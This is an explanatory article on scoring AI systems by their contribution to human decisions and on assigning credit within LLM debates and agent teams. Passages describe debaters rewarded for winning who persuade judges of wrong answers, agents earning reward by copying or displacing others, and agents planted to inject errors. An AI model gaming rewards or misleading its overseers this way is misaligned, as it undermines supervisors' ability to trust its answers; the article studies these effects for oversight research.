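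| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but they raised people's accuracy by different amounts, from 10 points to 25. The fifth AI was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet it raised their accuracy by 21 points. It helped significantly more than the first three AIs, although all three were more accurate than it was.

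People came fairly close to the best possible use of the last two AIs. If an AI's confidence showed exactly when it was right, a person could follow it in those cases and rely on their own answer in the rest. If the AI's errors were also unrelated to the person's, this would give an accuracy of 84% with the fourth AI and 81% with the fifth.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The two results are compatible if the confidence of many AIs in earlier experiments was uninformative, or if people had no feedback to teach them what it meant.

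Accuracy and sensitivity often go together in real models. On one reading test, their correlation was 0.84 across 102 versions of open language models. The most accurate model will therefore often give informative confidence too, but sensitivity is worth checking when two models are about equally accurate.

### Does a contribution score carry over?

The main objection to scoring an AI by its contribution to people is that the score is specific to one combination of AI, users and interface. A developer can measure an AI's standalone accuracy once, and every buyer can use the result to compare that AI with others on the same test. A contribution measured with medical students may be a poor guide to the AI's contribution with experienced doctors, or even with the same students a year later. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*,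 add that nobody can calculate a team's gain until the outcomes are known, and that researchers have a poor understanding of how the gain changes when developers update the AI or users learn.

In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, the same AI can be worth very different amounts to different people. Someone who is right 80% of the time earns an average of 0.1 per case working alone. Accepting every answer from the original credit-risk model would earn 0.46, so the model is worth at least 0.36 to this person. It is worth only 0.075 to the perfect user. Among the real users in *AutoAnalysis*, those recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants.

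Standalone accuracy is easier to carry from one setting to another, but it can be a poor guide to how much an AI will help. In *ChatBench* (2025), an AI's accuracy on a question had a correlation of only about 0.26 with how much it improved people's accuracy on that question. Noise may partly explain this low correlation, as with other contribution scores. Large differences in accuracy between models could also become much smaller once people used them. Combining the AI's accuracy with people's unaided accuracy predicted the team's results better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 depending on the procedure, but this requires testing people as well as the AI.

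A tester can reduce the problem by measuring the AI's contribution separately for different groups of users, such as beginners and experts, and reporting each result. If the AI helps every group, a buyer can reasonably expect it to help similar users elsewhere. If it helps beginners and harms experts, the average would be misleading. Repeating the test after a few weeks of use and after each major update would show whether the benefit lasts.

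Ferrario and colleagues recommend reporting whether a team achieves a gain, how large and stable the gain is, and how much extra work it takes. They subtract the extra work from the gain, using an exchange rate that each institution sets. A hospital might decide that each extra minute per case must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. A team that took three minutes longer per case and reduced the error rate by 1 percentage point would then not be worthwhile, even though it achieved complementarity.

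### Errors to correct and answers to spoil

It also helps to separate the AI errors a person could correct from the correct AI answers they could overturn. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong the *opportunity*, and the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong the *risk*. The AI's accuracy plus the opportunity is the highest accuracy the pair could achieve by choosing the right answer whenever either has it.

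Shi and colleagues measured both on 3,957 questions, including ones about spotting deception, unsafe plans and factual mistakes by AI systems. They compared the most common answer from three online raters with the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The raters' answer was right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet's 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy.

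The two accuracies show only that the risk was 2.8 points larger than the opportunity. If the risk had been 2.8% and the opportunity zero, the accuracies would not have changed, but the raters would have had nothing to add.

A tester can measure opportunity and risk before anyone builds an interface, because this requires only separate answers from the people and the AI. To find out what a new group of users could add, the tester needs only that group's unaided answers. The tester can measure the split again after people have used the AI to see whether they still catch its errors.

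In Shi and colleagues' data, they caught fewer. In one test, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them. The table compares the raters' answers with those Gemini gave on its own.

| | Raters alone | Raters with Gemini's help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raters' accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Raters right, Gemini wrong | 13.2% | 8% |
| Raters wrong, Gemini right | 14.2% | 7% |
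| Highest possible accuracy of the pair | 76.6% | 71% |

With help, the raters were slightly more accurate but less useful as a check on Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused these changes. The changes also varied greatly between tasks. With help from Sonnet, which suggested three possible answers to each question, raters' accuracy rose by more than 30 points on a test about bias and fell by 26 points on a test of facts, where Sonnet had no web search.

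A team with a large opportunity to improve may still gain little, because someone has to know whose answer to use. Shi and colleagues tried to automate this choice, mostly by comparing how confident the people and the AI were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of assistance, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They suggest testing interfaces that ask for a person's answer before showing the AI's, or that show the evidence the AI found without its conclusion, so that people keep making their own corrections.

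## Debates and teams of language models: who gets the credit

The people in those experiments took advice from one AI at a time. Some developers instead have two models argue, and a person or a third model decides which is right. Others have several models discuss a question and give one joint answer. In both arrangements the models respond to one another, which makes it harder to tell how much credit each one deserves for the result.

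### A debate is worth what it does for the judge

In a typical debate experiment, a question has two possible answers, and two copies of a model each argue for a different one. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The useful measure of a debate is its marginal contribution to the judge's accuracy, which is how often the judge is right with the debate minus how often the judge is right without it. A debater's own accuracy doesn't measure how well it argues, because the experimenter assigns the sides and every debater argues for the right answer half the time.

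In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how much debate improved judges' accuracy. The debaters could read a long story and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%, so it contributed 28 points in both cases.

Removing one debater leaves a single advisor who argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with this single-advisor setup in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one advisor, so the second debater's leave-one-out contribution was 10 percentage points. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage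 for debate when the debaters were AIs and people with strong prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19.

Debate helps a judge more when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source text. Results on other tasks were mixed.

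### Winning and informing

Developers usually train debaters by rewarding them for winning. Suppose the judge believes a debater with probability $c$ when it argues for the right answer and $w$ when it argues for the wrong one. If the debater argues each side half the time, it wins $(c+w)/2$ of its debates. The judge is right in $(c+1-w)/2$ of them, because the judge is right when the debater argues for the right answer and wins or argues for the wrong answer and loses.

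| Debater | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Debates won | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 85% | 65% | 75% | 60% |

The second debater wins more often but leaves the judge worse informed. Training debaters to win helps the judge only if it raises $c$ more than $w$, which should happen if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

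The evidence so far suggests that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, at least on reading questions. Khan and colleagues found this effect, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found it after training models to win debates. The 2024 paper found no such benefit from training a single advisor to persuade, which suggests that the judge needs a second debater who can point out false claims.

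Rewarding debaters directly for the judge's accuracy would create two new problems. The developer would need to know the right answers, which it lacks on the questions where supervisors most need help. A debater with the wrong answer would also get the highest reward by arguing badly, so the judge would get no practice at resisting a serious attempt to mislead.

### Discussion against voting

When models discuss a question and answer it themselves, there is no separate judge, so the natural comparison is with the same models working independently. The comparison has to account for the amount of text generated, because a discussion can be as long as many independent answers combined.

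To decide how many independent answers to compare a group with, He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, divide the number of tokens (pieces of text) the group writes by the average number one independent agent writes. If a discussion among four agents uses as many tokens as nine independent answers, they compare it with the majority vote of nine answers. They also compare it with the chance that at least one of the nine is right, which no method of choosing among those answers can beat.

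On six benchmarks where every agent had the same information, none of three published methods for letting agents work together, including debate, did significantly better than a vote. On graduate-level science questions, groups of 4, 8 and 16 debaters scored within about 2 points of the vote. On questions that required searching a large collection of web pages, groups of 8 and 16 debaters scored 16 to 18 points below it. He et al. explain that when every agent already has the evidence, a message mostly repeats what its reader knows.

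A reviewer model three times the members' size, added to choose among their answers, beat the vote by 4 to 13 points on all four benchmarks where it was tried. A reviewer of the members' own size was significantly better than the vote on only one of the four.

Discussion can help more when each agent knows something the others don't. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 three-option decisions, all agents share facts that favour a wrong option, but their private facts together favour the right one. Most agents working alone choose the wrong option, so a vote is easy to beat. The table therefore uses the second standard.

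| How four agents communicated | Group right | At least one equal-cost independent agent right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% |
| Debate, two rounds | 69% | 70% |
| Debate, three rounds, told that facts are split | 84% | 73% |
| Forwarding only their private facts | 96% | 65% |

Agents that forwarded their facts did about as well as a single agent with every fact and the same budget, which was right 94% of the time. In the weaker debates, agents sent conclusions based on partial information, and readers adopted the conclusions without getting the facts behind them.

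An agent can also get better at sharing facts with almost no change in its accuracy when working alone. He et al. trained a model on opening messages from its own group that stated all of the sender's private facts. When one agent had every fact, its accuracy was 92.7% before training and 92.6% after. When the facts were split among agents, the group's accuracy rose by 17.7 points on tasks that agents could solve alone with all the facts, an improvement that testing each agent alone would have missed.

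### Three trading specialists

Discussion may not help agents even when each has different information. In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave three language-model agents different data about 13 cryptocurrencies. One saw market prices, one saw blockchain activity, and one saw economic news and investor sentiment. Each agent chose a portfolio alone, each pair chose one after a debate, and all three chose one together.

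The table gives the Sharpe ratio of each portfolio over 1,037 trading days, averaged over five runs. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by how much returns vary, so higher is better.

| Who chose the portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|
| Market specialist | 1.54 |
| Blockchain specialist | 1.18 |
| Economy specialist | 0.83 |
| Market and blockchain | 1.34 |
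| Market and economy | 1.10 |
| Blockchain and economy | 0.98 |
| All three | 1.33 |

No debate did as well as the market specialist alone. Each pair's result was slightly below the average of its members' individual results. Pei and colleagues suggest that the specialists often had good reasons to disagree, and that forcing them to agree weakened useful signals.

The results vary a lot between runs, and the pattern has exceptions. In one run with each of seven versions of the underlying model, the best pair beat the best specialist in two runs and tied in one.

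Pei and colleagues used Shapley values to decide how much weight to give each specialist, and set the value of an empty group to zero. Applying the formula to the Sharpe ratios in the table gives 0.70 for the market specialist, 0.46 for the blockchain specialist and 0.17 for the economy specialist. The economy specialist's value is positive even though it made every non-empty group it joined worse, because all of its credit comes from the orders in which it is added first and compared with having no portfolio.

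The economy specialist may still have been useful. The debates tested its contribution to a negotiated portfolio, but the final system was mostly a weighted average of the specialists' separate portfolios. A specialist that makes a debate worse might reduce the risk of that average. The system nevertheless set the weights in the average using credit from the debates.

The full system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.51, about the same as the market specialist, and its largest loss from a peak was 34%, compared with the specialist's 47%. With equal weights and the same risk controls, the ratio was 1.37. Replacing only the Shapley credit with equal credit lowered the full system's ratio by 0.06, so Shapley credit accounted for less than half of the gain over equal weights. The best specialist is a hard benchmark to match, because nobody knew in advance which specialist would do best.

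### Dividing the reward in training

When developers use credit as a reward in reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. He and colleagues tested several ways to reward agents in a group that searches software documentation for contradictory passages. The group's answer contains every contradiction that any member reports.

In the worked example, the documents contain four contradictions. Each one the group finds adds 0.25 to its score, and each false report subtracts 0.0625. Member 1 reports two real contradictions. Member 2 reports one of those two and a false one. Member 3 reports three false ones. Together they find two real contradictions and make four false reports, so the group's score is 0.25.

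He et al. compare each member's own success, team reward and Shapley credit. The leave-one-out column shows the results of the same scoring for the groups with one member missing.

| Member | Own success | Team reward | Leave-one-out | Shapley credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: two real | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2: one real, one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | −0.063 | 0.063 |
| 3: three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
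| Total | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 |

An own-success reward counts the contradiction twice because two members found it. A team reward gives member 3, who only did harm, as much credit as member 1. Leave-one-out gives nobody credit for the contradiction, because the group would still have it if either finder left. Shapley credit gives each finder half of the contradiction's value and counts each false report against the member who made it.

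Shapley credit is easy to calculate here because the score is a sum over separate reports. Shapley values are additive, so He and colleagues can treat each report as its own small game. If $k$ members make the same report, each gets $1/k$ of what that report adds to or subtracts from the score.

They then trained a small model for 40 steps with each rule, using a different score called F1. If the group makes $r$ reports, $h$ of which are real, and the documents contain $t$ contradictions, the score is

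$$F_1=\frac{2h}{r+t}.$$

The table shows results for groups of four on new documents. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the group found.

| Training reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
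| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% |

The model trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but groups made up of that model did worse than untrained groups. This is partly because adding a report raises a member's expected F1 whenever the report's chance of being real is more than half the member's current F1. A member with an F1 of 8% therefore gains from adding any report with more than a 4% chance of being real, and the group ends up with every member's false reports.

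The rule that He and colleagues call Shapley credit also included some team reward, and it passed part of each member's credit to other members whose messages that member cited. In a separate test where each agent could open only some of the documents, plain Shapley shares did about as well as this rule. In groups of eight, the trained model had much higher precision than the untrained model, but its F1 was only 20.1%, compared with 19.5%.

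### When several answers are the same

The same problem arises when one model writes several answers to a question during training. Rewarding each correct answer separately tends to make the model repeat one successful method. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the answers as a team and reward each for how much it adds to the variety of correct solutions.

Cooperative policy optimization turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Wrong answers add nothing to the team's value. If $m$ correct answers are identical, the value is $\log(1+\eta m)$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. If they are completely different, the value is $m\log(1+\eta)$, which is larger.

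Chen and colleagues prove that when $M$ correct answers are identical and unrelated to the rest, each has a Shapley value of

$$\frac{1}{M}\log(1+\eta M).$$

Suppose seven correct answers use the same method, an eighth uses a completely different one, and $\eta$ is 1. The Shapley values are 0.30 for each of the seven and 0.69 for the eighth. The leave-one-out contributions are 0.13 for each of the seven and 0.69 for the eighth. The scoring method divides a fixed total reward, here 8 points, in proportion to credit. With Shapley values, the eighth answer gets 2 points and the others get 0.86 each. With leave-one-out, the eighth would get 3.4 and the others 0.66 each, even though their method is just as correct.

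Chen and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics problems, with eight answers per question. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate rewards (GRPO) | 28.4% | 39.3% |
| Best method with a bonus for variety | 32.9% | 44.4% |
| Cooperative policy optimization | 35.3% | 46.9% |

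The trained models' answers also became more varied in wording and, according to a language model that compared them, in reasoning. The models were more likely to produce at least one correct solution in many attempts, which suggests that the variety was useful.

Shapley values had a smaller advantage over leave-one-out. In a direct comparison, single-answer accuracy was 49.0% with Shapley values and 48.2% with leave-one-out. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct was 66.5% with Shapley values and 64.1% with leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues report no error bars for these differences.

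Sharing credit weakens the reward for copying but doesn't remove it. In the worked example from He and colleagues, member 2 earns half the value of a contradiction that member 1 also found, and would earn the same by copying it. This conflicts with the claim by Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no Shapley credit. Numerai's modellers could have exploited the reward for copying with extra accounts.

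### Fair shares and useful incentives

Leave-one-out gives no credit for duplicates, which can create the right incentive over many runs even though it looks unfair in a single run. Suppose two agents each have an independent 50% chance of finding a contradiction worth 1 point, so the group finds it 75% of the time. If one agent's chance rises by 10 percentage points, the group's chance rises by only 5, because half the time the other agent would have found it anyway.

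The agent's average leave-one-out credit rises by 0.05 points, which matches the group's gain. Its average Shapley credit rises by 0.075, because it also gets half a point whenever both agents find the contradiction. Shapley credit therefore encourages the agent to spend too much effort on things its colleagues are likely to find.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove more generally that leave-one-out credit pushes each agent, on average, in the same direction as giving every agent the group's reward. Shapley credit computed by deleting agents, as in the two training studies above, has no such guarantee.

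If team reward already pushes agents in the right direction, leave-one-out can help only by reducing noise. Under team reward, an agent's reward also depends on the other agents' luck, so it often doesn't match the quality of the agent's own action. This noise may partly explain why team reward did poorly after only 40 steps in the contradiction study.

Ben-Gal and Tong also examine systems in which a router chooses one agent's answer. Suppose the router chooses the first of two agents 80% of the time, and a right answer is worth 1 point. The table compares the first agent's leave-one-out contribution with its reward under a rule that rewards it only when the router chooses it.

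| Who is right | Average pay for being chosen | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| First agent only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second agent only | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, the first gets a reward for taking the second's place, even though the system would do just as well without the first. This resembles rewarding a debater for winning, because in both cases an agent can increase its reward without improving the final answer.

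Ben-Gal and Tong tested the effect of noise using grade-school mathematics problems, with teams of nine agents and a router that chose at random. Agents trained on estimated contributions learned faster than those trained on team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. When they doubled the learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained on team reward ended up clearly worse than before training, but none of those trained on contributions did. In teams of three, where there is less noise from other agents, contribution scores gave no advantage.

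### What it costs to measure credit

Chen and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values quickly because the eight answers already existed. A training step took 320.6 seconds with Shapley values, compared with 316.9 seconds with separate rewards. For larger sets, they estimate the values by adding answers in random orders and averaging each answer's contribution.

Calculating credit takes much more computation when each possible group has to hold its own discussion. Pei and colleagues needed seven portfolios a day for three specialists, and they consider exact Shapley values practical for up to about five specialists. For teams of up to twelve, they found that sampling 500 random orders gave errors below 10% of the largest Shapley value. But 500 orders of twelve agents would still involve about 2,300 of the 4,095 possible groups, so sampling would save less than half of the discussions.

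Estimating how a discussion would have gone without one agent is also difficult because that agent may have changed what the others said. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the discussion up to the agent's first message, then either letting the others continue without it or replacing it with a fixed reference model. They have not tested the method. The first version measures whether the agent helped at all, and the second measures whether it helped more than the reference model would have.

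Estimating contributions from ordinary training data avoids these extra discussions, but the estimates can be very noisy. In Ben-Gal and Tong's system, the router learned to favour some agents, so there was little data on the others. Training updates based on exact leave-one-out credit were about a third as noisy as updates based on team reward. Updates based on estimated credit were almost twice as noisy as team-reward updates early in training and 15 times as noisy later.

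### Asking a language model to assign credit

It takes less computation to give a language model the transcript and ask how much each agent contributed. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) tried this in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, using teams of two honest agents and three that deliberately introduced errors. GPT-4o mini scored the final answer and estimated each agent's contribution to it. Agents gained credibility by contributing to good answers and lost it by contributing to bad ones, and another model used these scores when combining later answers.

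The scores often helped. On grade-school mathematics, one team's accuracy was 75.5% with them and 65% without. But a majority vote did better on that test, even though most of the agents were trying to cause errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging contributions, since the judge had to follow complicated reasoning to decide who had helped.

They also conclude that the judge's estimates closely imitate Shapley values, because credibility scores followed similar paths over time with both methods. But they used Shapley values for agents that didn't communicate and the judge for agents that did, so this comparison doesn't show whether the judge's estimates were accurate for any particular discussion.

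The results depended heavily on the judge's ability. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model reduced the best team's accuracy on the mathematics test by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini judged unreliably. One agent alone had solved 32% of the problems before the discussion, while the credibility system solved 12% to 16% after it. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to assign credit might do better by solving the problems itself.

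A developer can check a judge's estimates before using them in training. With three agents, exact Shapley values need only seven group results per question, so the developer could calculate them for a few hundred questions with known answers and compare them with the estimates. The sample should include duplicated findings and persuasive mistakes, since a judge may reward an agent for sounding influential.
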